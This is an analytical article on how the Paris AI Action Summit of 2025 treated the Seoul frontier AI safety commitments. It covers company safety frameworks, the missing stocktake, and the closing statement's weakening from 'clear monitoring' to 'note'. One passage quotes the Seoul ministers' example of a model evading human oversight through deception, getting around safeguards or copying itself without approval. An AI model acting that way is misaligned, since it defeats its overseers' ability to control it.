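# How the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 treated frontier safety commitments

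## What the Seoul summit left for Paris to do

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series of international summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with the AI Safety Summit. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, in May 2024. In Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised that before the French summit they would each publish a document explaining how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. Governments made a separate promise with the same deadline. Judging how Paris treated these promises requires knowing what they contained and whether anyone had agreed to check them.

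The term "frontier AI", central to the summit series, dates from Bletchley. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union warned of particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, by which they meant general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The companies in Seoul kept the definition but dropped the narrower systems. A model therefore stops counting as frontier AI as better ones overtake it. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, including its statement that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

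AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their safety, also go back to Bletchley. The UK launched the first, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) put its funding at £100 million, far more than its American and EU counterparts had. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a group of governments and leading developers backed testing frontier models before and after release. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed a Statement of Intent on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes with that statement as its founding document, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Experts from nine countries and the EU were due to hold the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November.

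The other institution is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UK's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio and his colleagues to summarising existing research, without making policy recommendations. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, and ministers there looked forward to the final one before Paris. Governments could use it to learn how serious a risk was, but its remit did not include judging whether a given company had kept its commitments.

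### What the companies promised

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its frontier models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two parts. The company first names the conditions, usually a capability that a model might acquire, under which continuing without extra safeguards would be too dangerous. It then commits to adding those safeguards if a model meets the conditions, or to halting further development and release if the safeguards fall short. For example, a company might choose the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, test each new model for it, and hold back any model that has it until protections are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks before the Seoul summit. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the summit extended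 the practice to thirteen more firms.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text, lists what companies agreed to do. They commit to assessing a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They are to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. They must also describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or strengthening security around unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Finally, they agree to set out in advance what they will do if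 a model reaches a threshold, and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below it.

That last undertaking is the strongest in the document, but its force depends almost entirely on where a company sets the threshold. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has crossed it. The governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters give input "as appropriate", but the company decides. A company that sets its threshold very high, or words it loosely, may never have to stop. The early frameworks had already drawn this complaint. Pistillo notes that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI's framework means by "meaningfully improved assistance"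 with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies commit to keep investing in their ability to do all this, assign staff and resources to it, and tell the public how they are carrying it out. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the public benefit justifies, but they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. They can also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and the reasons for it.

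The only action with a deadline was publishing a safety framework, which the companies undertook to do "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". Publication was also how they would demonstrate that they had met the other commitments. Each framework was therefore both a set of promises about future models and the main evidence that the company had kept its promise to the summit. A reader could confirm from it that the company had a policy, but a document written by the company itself could not establish whether the company followed that policy.

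The commitments were voluntary. No law backed them, and the text contains no penalty for a company that publishes late, in little detail or not at all. Bengio welcomed them in a UK government press release from the first day of the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute that access. That press report concerned a different promise, made only six months before Seoul, so it proves little about the new commitments, but it does show how a voluntary commitment could lapse for months with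 no consequence beyond bad press.

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, officials added four companies to the UK government's list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). The list now had twenty companies, three of them Chinese. It did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese firm whose cheap and capable model had just sent Nvidia's share price down.

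The late additions broadened the list, but a company that joined on that Friday without a framework had only a weekend to write one before the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research non-profit METR, shows that some of the twenty companies met the deadline and others missed it.

### What the governments promised

States made their own promise in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed on 22 May 2024, the summit's second day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full text, along with the leaders' declaration and the Statement of Intent from the day before.

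The ministers said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. One example was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without a person's explicit approval. The ministers' stated ambition was to develop proposals "for consideration" before the French summit.

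The UK government described this in stronger terms than the wording supports. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* says the countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself contains a plan to collaborate and an ambition to draft proposals. No minister committed to adopting a threshold, in Paris or anywhere else, and the statement assigned nobody to write the first draft, though the Paris summit was less than nine months away.

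In the same release, Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. If governments had produced a common account of severe risk, outsiders could have compared each company's threshold with it and asked why one firm's was higher than another's. Without it, they could judge each company only by the standard it had set for itself.

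China's representatives attended in person and joined the ministers' discussion, but China is not listed as a signatory of the statement. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, had signed the company commitments the day before. It had therefore agreed to take input on thresholds from its home government, as appropriate, although that government had not joined the effort to define them.

### Whether anyone owed a stocktake

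A stocktake is a formal, collective review of whether companies did what they had promised. For the Seoul commitments, it would have meant comparing the companies' frameworks with each other and with the eight paragraphs of the commitments, then publishing a finding under the authority of the summit or a body it had chosen. A company publishing its own framework does not amount to a stocktake, nor does a panel of executives describing their policies. Independent researchers can grade the frameworks, and their reviews may be more thorough than anything governments would agree to, but those reviews carry no collective authority.

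None of the Seoul texts required anyone to hold an outside review. Only the companies made the commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them, and France is mentioned only as the host of the summit that served as the deadline. The closest provision is paragraph VIII, under which companies explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company that allowed no outside check could comply by saying so.

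The governments' own documents are no firmer. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders of ten countries and the EU, France among them, "note" the company commitments. In the next paragraph they "welcome" the Statement of Intent on safety science, a deliberate difference in diplomatic drafting. The Statement of Intent mentions reporting progress, but only the progress of governments and their institutes in safety research. Ministers also recognised an increasing role for themselves in promoting credible external evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries. Such evaluations test what a model can do, not whether a company has kept its promises. The leaders wrote that they looked forward to the French summit but set no agenda for it. These texts don't rule out a private understanding between the hosts of the two summits, but France had signed nothing that required a review.

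Observers expected more than this, though less than critics later tended to assume. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, came closest to describing a session on the subject. In the UK government's release of 21 May, he looked forward to discussing his company's framework "alongside other companies" at the French summit. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, but he named no official reviewer. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought international agreement on red lines was vital, which relates to the governments' promise on thresholds.

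Some press coverage conflated the companies' and governments' promises. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* included the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", although companies were to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit and governments had only hoped to have proposals ready by then. MLex was more exact in February 2025, writing that signatories were expected to share their efforts ahead of Paris.

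The UK tried to keep attention on the frameworks between the two summits. Its institute and Garfinkel's centre organised a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area for 21 and 22 November 2024, which the UK AI Safety Institute (2024) billed as a "Road to France" event. They planned for about 100 guests from signatory companies and research organisations to discuss the hardest problems in designing and implementing safety frameworks. The UK government hoped the talks would show companies where to strengthen their plans. This was probably the closest officials came to examining the companies' progress together before the deadline, but it was an invitation-only technical workshop led by the UK. The French hosts could decide whether to carry that work into the summit.

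## How France rebuilt the agenda around innovation and public-interest AI

France began by changing the name from the AI Safety Summit, used at Bletchley, to the AI Action Summit. Anne Bouverot, the special envoy President Emmanuel Macron had appointed to organise it, explained the choice in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and kept people from being "on the front foot". The hosts preferred "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

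In the same interview, Bouverot opposed any further voluntary commitments but said "we should take stock of what has been agreed", referring to the promises companies had made in Seoul two months earlier. Her interviewer objected that "voluntary" basically meant nobody was checking. Bouverot conceded the point and proposed technical standards and "transparent publication of where you stand" against them. That comes close to a stocktake, though she did not say who would carry it out or what the companies would have to submit. The idea was still in the official plans in February 2025, but by then the organisers had built the summit around other things.

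The French also made the summit much bigger. The British capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French foreign ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and 500 representatives of civil society. CSIS judged that these numbers made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest and investment. The larger attendance also meant that most governments in Paris had no domestic company that had signed the Seoul commitments, and so no domestic company's safety framework to ask about, because the twenty signatories came from only six countries.

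India co-chaired the summit. Its officials sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on global governance. Macron said he and Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared the leadership to deliver an "inclusive message".

### The five tracks

The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes five tracks of preparation, each led by an envoy who coordinated a "contact group" of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners. More than 700 people took part in these groups, which met regularly from the summer of 2024. A steering committee with members from about 40 countries and international institutions gave them general guidance, but the groups were responsible for producing the summit's results.

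| Track | Envoy | What the organisers wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform to develop shared data, open models and other AI resources |
| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | A project to spread AI to more languages, countries and sectors, and respect for copyright |
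| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical tools, common standards and studies of particular risks |
| Global Governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A shared account of what AI governance should cover |

Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of the Trust in AI track, along with cybersecurity, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. Poupard's group brought together more than 20 states, the European Commission, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. The organisers defined its work through three "public goods": science, solutions and standards. They credited Bletchley with starting on the science by launching the effort to establish a scientific consensus. Paris was to add technical tools that anyone could use and work on common standards so that countries would converge on a high level of safety. The organisers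 promised work on AI's effects on cybersecurity, on controlling serious risks from malicious use, and on whether AI was damaging the integrity of information.

They added that the summit would be an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by major AI companies. The Australian government, which took part in the track, understood its scope in the same way. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) says that the track aimed to improve the institutions and efforts that had come out of Bletchley and Seoul, and names the Frontier AI Safety Commitments among them. The company commitments therefore had a nominal place in the summit's structure.

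The governance group had a broader and more abstract task. Its co-chairs were Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, and Abhishek Singh of India's ministry of electronics and information technology. The group brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, and met for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier described its mandate as finding points of consensus, mapping the fields and needs of AI governance, and producing material for later work, notably at the United Nations. The members agreed from the start that "governance" could mean codes of conduct, open standards or voluntary commitments as well as regulation.

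The resulting map listed familiar principles such as transparency, accountability and safety alongside newer concerns, including linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI. Singh and Verdier reported that the group thought good governance depended as much on public infrastructure, open standards and skills as on texts and commitments. They wrote that the group's discussions of how to make different countries' standards and policies work together were important but "inconclusive". The co-chairs themselves thought that such varied issues called for designing a global governance system, but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated this.

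### The hosts' reasons

The hosts put wider access first. Bouverot said in 2024 that wherever she travelled, in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe, people wanted help with computing power, data and practical training so that they could take part in AI's development. She did not want the summit to be a conversation only "for the happy few". The organisers wrote in the press kit that just seven countries took part in all the major international AI governance initiatives, while 119 took part in none. They widened the summit in response, and many of the newcomers had more pressing concerns than how American developers set their risk thresholds.

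The summit's organisers linked access to AI with the concentration of power. In the AI Action Summit press kit, they objected that a few private actors controlled too much of the AI market and warned that countries with no leverage over the technology would lose sovereignty. Their remedy was public-interest AI, in which governments, companies and donors would pay for datasets, open models and tools that everyone could use. Smaller countries and firms would then depend less on the dominant suppliers.

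The same worry about concentration had made influential people in France suspicious of frontier safety. Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion had co-chaired the government's AI commission, which delivered its report to Macron in March 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, the commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier models as hype in this report and suggested that talk of such risks legitimised barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to already dominant companies, most of them American.

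On that view, safety rules for the most capable models are partly a competition problem, because established firms can absorb the cost of complying more easily than start-ups can. This is a serious argument against some kinds of regulation but a weak one against reviewing the Seoul commitments, which applied mainly to the large developers, which had already accepted them. Anyone who distrusts dominant companies also has good reason to check their promises in public.

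The hosts were willing to stress AI's energy use as a risk, and they asked the industry to reduce it. They called the sector's energy use "untenable" and cited forecasts that its needs would grow tenfold between 2023 and 2026. Milmo (2025), in *‘Engine of inequality’*, reported for the Guardian that Bouverot raised the subject again when she opened the summit. Macron, however, treated energy mainly as a selling point. He told investors that France produces more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power and had exported 90 terawatt-hours the previous year, so it had room for a lot of data centres. He adapted Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug".

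On jobs, Bouverot rejected the fear that AI would soon eliminate most work. She estimated that about 80% of jobs would change, while others would disappear or be created. She wanted governments to learn from countries such as Germany, where employers discuss technological change with unions. She and her colleagues expected this track to produce shared examples more than binding agreements.

Macron made the economic case most bluntly in his speech closing the first day (Macron, 2025, transcribed as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He called the summit a "wake-up call" for Europe's strategy. He said that Europe was usually too slow, that it had to simplify its regulations and "synchronize with the rest of the world", and that European firms should buy European AI. He promised to approve data centres the way France had rebuilt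 Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge, streamlined procedures and a fixed deadline. He also promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and left smart regulation and the public interest for the leaders to discuss the next day. He did not mention severe risks from frontier models.

In her opinion article *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, Bouverot (2025) made a milder version of the same case. She argued that Europe should not hold back AI "through excessive caution" or let others decide Europe's future. She wrote that the summit gave France a chance to show off its AI companies and announce new investment, as well as a place to discuss where the technology was heading.

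### "Science fiction" and DeepSeek

Bouverot made her best-known remark at the opening ceremony on 10 February. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quoted her as calling for what she considered an overdue move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". She also said that AI should develop in step with the ecological transition, and urged participants to focus on uses that serve the public interest.

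She had already used the phrase in her introduction to the press kit, where she wrote of making AI less mysterious "in a shift from science fiction to reality". She was describing a week of public events that would show people what AI could do and involve artists and young people, so the contrast was between popular images of AI and its everyday uses. The organisers also hung banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

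Shortly before the summit, though, Bouverot tied the idea directly to frontier risks. She told an interviewer that Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over generative AI, when there was something of science fiction in the air. Asked about the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, which was missing from the Paris agenda, she replied that there was no evidence of that risk today. Her opinion article does list "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises. She evidently knew that people worried about it, but did not think the evidence justified organising a summit around it.

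That is a defensible position on what today's models can do, but companies may still need safety frameworks, which are largely plans for models that do not exist yet.

DeepSeek added urgency in the last weeks before the summit. In January 2025 the Chinese company released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest available, and partly in response, political leaders began to rally around national champions. The release suited the French argument that newcomers could still catch up, and Macron said France was "back in the race". But it cannot explain the redesign, because Bouverot had described the new name, the priority for public-interest AI and the focus on work six months earlier, and the contact groups had been meeting since the summer. Judging by the timing, DeepSeek probably made the economic message more persuasive, though Macron did not mention the company in his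 speech on 10 February.

### What the summit launched

The main product of the public-interest track was Current AI, a foundation to pay for the shared resources that the hosts had been calling for. The British technology trade association techUK reports in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* that the foundation started with $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce. Before the launch, Bouverot had said partner governments would provide half of the funding, with industry and philanthropic donors each contributing a quarter. The launch figure did not come with a breakdown, but if that split held, about $200 million would be public money.

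Ten governments, including those of Germany, Chile, India and Nigeria, signed a charter committing them to support Current AI, a foundation based in Paris, according to the French Foreign Ministry's May 2025 briefing, *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). Signing did not in itself mean contributing a stated sum. The ministry gave the initial investment as 400 million euros, not dollars. It said the foundation planned to finance work on multilingual AI, child protection, safety tools and the controlled sharing of data in education, health and science. Three months after the launch, the ministry named no projects that the foundation had funded.

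The Coalition for Sustainable AI covered the environmental part of the agenda. France leads it with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. The coalition began with 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies, including Nvidia, IBM and the French electricity company EDF. By May 2025 the French Foreign Ministry counted almost 140 partners, including 14 countries. Bouverot wanted the coalition to standardise how companies measure AI's environmental impact and to encourage more efficient hardware and software. Companies did not have to cut their energy use to join. CSIS found that the summit's agreement contained no substantial commitments to do more about AI's environmental effects.

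Another initiative launched at the summit, ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), develops free, open-source software that helps online platforms detect and report child sexual abuse material. Discord, OpenAI and Roblox support it, and the Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University hosted it in its early stages. Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025) reported that speakers on the first day argued for a shared collection of software and data to deal with such material and with hate speech. This is useful work on a harm that is already widespread, but it concerns what people post and share online and has little bearing on whether a developer can control the severe risks of its own frontier models.

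The largest sums were for investment in French AI rather than safety. Macron announced 109 billion euros, which he said was private money that would come from French and foreign investors over the coming years. The biggest contributor was the United Arab Emirates, whose investment firm MGX planned to build a campus in France with a data centre of up to one gigawatt. The French foreign ministry put the cost at 50 billion euros, although the initial announcement gave a range of 30 to 50 billion. Amazon accounted for another 6 billion. Macron argued that, relative to the size of the two markets, the total matched recent announcements in the United States.

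Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed on 11 February with InvestAI, which she presented as a 200-billion-euro programme. According to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025), the AI Champions initiative, a group of companies and investors, had already promised 150 billion euros of private money. The Commission's programme added the other 50 billion, so new public money made up at most a quarter of the total. The plans included 20 billion euros for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models.

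The investments were also pledges, and in that respect no firmer than the promises companies had made in Seoul, but the hosts wanted to display them. Macron had an audience of investors, a total to announce and a comparison with the United States ready, while nobody had prepared anything similar for the safety frameworks.

### Who was responsible for the company commitments

The organisers placed the commitments in the Trust in AI track but did not make the planned review a task. For most other tracks, the press kit describes something for a group to build, such as a platform, a network of observatories or a map of governance. For the Seoul commitments, it mentions only an "opportunity" to take stock. It does not name anyone to collect the frameworks, give companies a format for reporting on the eight paragraphs they had accepted, or mention a published finding. Poupard's group may have discussed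 the commitments in private, but the French foreign ministry did not mention them in its May 2025 summary of the summit's results. It wrote that France had sought to widen the subject of AI "beyond risks".

The summit programme had no session on the safety frameworks of the companies that had made commitments in Seoul. It began with a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of cultural events. On the 10th, the Grand Palais hosted a forum of talks and panels, which the organisers said would focus largely on solutions that AI could offer. Heads of state and government met there in plenary on the 11th, while companies and investors gathered at Station F, a campus for start-ups. The organisers also ran an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI and cybersecurity specialists worked through simulated crises. The AI Action Summit press kit only outlines each day, so it cannot by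 itself prove that there was no session on the frameworks. However, RUSI stated that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had committed in Seoul, and CSIS reported that none of them presented its framework at the event. Other organisations arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

The governance group could have taken the job on, since it counted voluntary commitments as a form of governance and had seven months to work. Instead, it compiled a review of initiatives by international organisations, regional bodies and coalitions, relying on what those behind the initiatives reported about their own work. Its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review. Singh and Verdier explained that they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations", and left the document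 with the group's members and others for use in later work.

That sentence applies at least as strongly to the company commitments, though it was not written about them, because safety frameworks are also self-reported. To check one, reviewers would have needed technical staff, access to information that companies may withhold, and a mandate that both companies and governments accepted. The AI safety institutes had some of the expertise but no such mandate. The contact groups, which included companies, were in an even weaker position to judge the frameworks. The organisers also did not schedule a modest public session for each company to present its framework and answer questions, which would have needed much less preparation.

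It is harder to establish whether the organisers left out a review of the frameworks on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment's account of the French commission and Bouverot's remarks on loss of control show that the people in charge thought frontier risks had received too much attention. In 2024 Bouverot had also asked what a summit about "red teaming or frontier models" would mean to citizens around the world (red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A review of the frameworks was therefore probably a low priority for her. But she had proposed taking stock without being asked to, and the organisers repeated the aim in print days before the summit. They seem to have had a loose intention that no one was responsible for carrying out, rather than a plan to bury the commitments.

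## How the clause on voluntary commitments was drafted

Frank Hersey of the news service MLex saw an early draft of the summit's closing statement that read "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved on the voluntary commitments", meaning those from Bletchley and Seoul. The statement that governments signed on 11 February 2025 replaced this promise with "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) compared the two wordings two days later.

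The original sentence would have fallen short of a stocktake, because it gave nobody the job of monitoring and set no date, no standard for judging progress and no duty to publish the results. Like the rest of the statement, it would also have been non-binding. But none of the Seoul texts had contained even this much. If the sentence had survived, anyone could have asked the signatories a year later what their monitoring had found.

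### The drafts in order

The records of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, are the best guide to the timetable, because the European Commission needed the Council's permission to endorse the statement. The Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the start of this process to 19 November 2024, when the Commission told the Council it intended to take part in the summit and endorse its non-binding statements. The Council authorised the Commission to negotiate them on 2 December.

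Eleven days later, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described a draft closing statement whose drafters hoped for an international consensus on a system of AI governance. They also expected to create a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) and the international network of AI safety institutes.

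It is not known whether this draft also contained the promise of "clear monitoring". Hersey saw both texts, and both seem to have mentioned the network of institutes, since he wrote in February that the final statement had dropped the network's work. But the Commission showed member states further drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the promise could have come from one of the earlier January versions. The drafters may have weakened the clause over several weeks or within a few days.

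The drafters had written the clause by 30 January at the latest. A full draft with that date contains the words "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The AI newsletter Transformer received the draft from several sources and published it in *Leaked* the week before the summit.

EU governments had little time to discuss this version. Their telecommunications working party held a video meeting on 31 January, and the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists written comments from Austria dated the same day. On 4 February the Commission submitted what it called the final version, revised in response to the delegations' feedback. The next day, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked member states to answer yes or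 no by noon on 6 February.

All EU governments had answered yes by that evening, after two extensions of the deadline, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Only Italy attached a statement, saying it wanted to decide later whether to join the planned public-interest AI platform because there were "not enough details" about it. No government formally asked for firmer follow-up on the company commitments.

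On 7 February the Council of the European Union circulated the text again, with what it described as a minor update to the title. This version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same clause on voluntary commitments as the leaked draft.

| Date | Version | On the voluntary commitments | On AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 13 December 2024 | Draft closing statement seen by MLex | Unknown | A new global forum, with contributions from the safety institutes' network |
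| Undated | Early draft that MLex quoted after the summit | "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | Apparently included the work of the safety institutes' network |
| 30 January 2025 | Draft published by Transformer | "we note the voluntary commitments launched there" | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums |
| 7 February 2025 | Text circulated by the Council of the EU | Same as 30 January | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" |
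| 11 February 2025 | Final statement | Same as 30 January | Same as 30 January |

Transformer reported that few people expected substantial revisions to the leaked draft, and there were hardly any. The French president's office published the final text as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The body of the statement differs from the leak only in replacing "XX countries" with "over 100 countries". Even small errors remained, such as "though the creation of network of Observatories". The official version also includes a list of signatories and three footnotes that are not in the leak as Transformer published it. One footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, another names the nine founding members of the public-interest platform, and the third links a phrase about dialogue to an earlier UN summit on the information society.

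The Council's text of 7 February differs slightly more from the final statement than the leak does. It contains a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, which fits the work of the summit's governance group. The final statement returns to the vaguer sentence from 30 January. Either someone reopened that paragraph after the EU's vote, or the French published from a different version. If the text could still be changed that late, nobody restored the promise of monitoring.

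The clause had reached its final form at least eleven days before the summit opened, so neither the leaders' discussions in Paris nor American objections in the last week could have produced it. Austria's comments also came too late to affect it. Pressure from Washington, EU members or anyone else involved in the drafting may have influenced the clause earlier in January, but the Council's notes do not record what each delegation asked for.

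The hosts seem more likely to have been cutting back the whole statement than targeting this one sentence. Hersey (2025) reported on 4 February, in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, that they had lowered their ambitions "again", this time on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Drafters who have to satisfy dozens of governments often remove whatever might cause an argument, and a promise to monitor mostly American companies could easily have caused one. Bouverot and her colleagues were wary of the focus on frontier risks, so they also had little reason to fight for the sentence, although their press kit still mentioned taking stock of the commitments.

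### What "note" means

Diplomats choose verbs carefully because governments that disagree about a subject can often still agree on how strongly to mention it. To "note" a document is to acknowledge that it exists without giving an opinion on it. To "welcome" it is to approve of it, and to "endorse" it is to support its contents. Governments that "commit to" something promise to act themselves. During drafting, the verb in the Paris clause therefore changed from "commit to", the strongest of these, to "note", the weakest.

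Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, discussed the clause in a commentary carried by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade. It wrote that "noted" in diplomatic language "falls just short of ignoring and far from endorsing, supporting, or encouraging". Diplo admired the summit and was glad to see attention move from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good, so it may have been inclined to emphasise the snub.

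The rest of the statement supports this reading, though, because the drafters used stronger verbs for other things. In the same sentence, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their essential part in international cooperation on AI safety, but only "note" the commitments that came out of them. Elsewhere they speak of "welcoming" an observatory on AI's energy use.

The commentary on eTrade for all also treats the title as a sign of lower ambition, because the Paris text is a "statement" whereas Bletchley and Seoul produced "declarations". This is much weaker evidence, because the official French version is titled *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025).

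Leaders in Seoul had also used the verb "note" for the company commitments, so its use in Paris was not a step down. In May 2024, however, the companies had only just made their promises, and governments had no conduct to approve or criticise. By the Paris summit, the deadline for publishing safety frameworks had arrived, and governments could have welcomed the frameworks that existed, expressed regret about the missing ones or asked someone to compare them.

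Their language on the United Nations did become firmer over the same nine months. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders "welcome discussions" on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology then still under negotiation. By February 2025 the General Assembly had adopted the compact, and the participants in Paris followed up on the earlier promise and "reaffirmed their commitment" to start the global dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel it set out.

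The verb "note" is reasonably defensible because the promises belonged to the companies. Governments cannot commit to publishing somebody else's safety framework, and those with no domestic company among the twenty may not have wanted to approve promises they had played no part in. Diplomats use "note" for this kind of case. A draft declaration for the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, uses the phrase "take note" about a charter on spreading access to AI, which it describes as voluntary and non-binding. But this does not justify dropping the monitoring, since governments can follow a company's progress without adopting its promises as their own.

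The words "launched there" also left unclear which commitments the clause meant. Companies had made promises at both earlier summits, on testing at Bletchley and on safety frameworks at Seoul. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text uses the term "voluntary commitments" for its contents, so specialists would have recognised the reference. Other readers could not have learned from the Paris statement who had promised what, or that the promises were due at that summit.

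### What the statement contains and leaves out

The statement is short, at six numbered paragraphs, and has six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to narrow digital divides
- ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and support sustainable growth
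- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Safety therefore appears as one quality among seven within a single priority. Under the words "To deliver on these priorities", the signatories then describe the public-interest AI platform, the work on energy and a network of observatories on jobs. None of these is mainly about safety. The platform comes closest, as it is to support work on auditing AI systems, among many other things.

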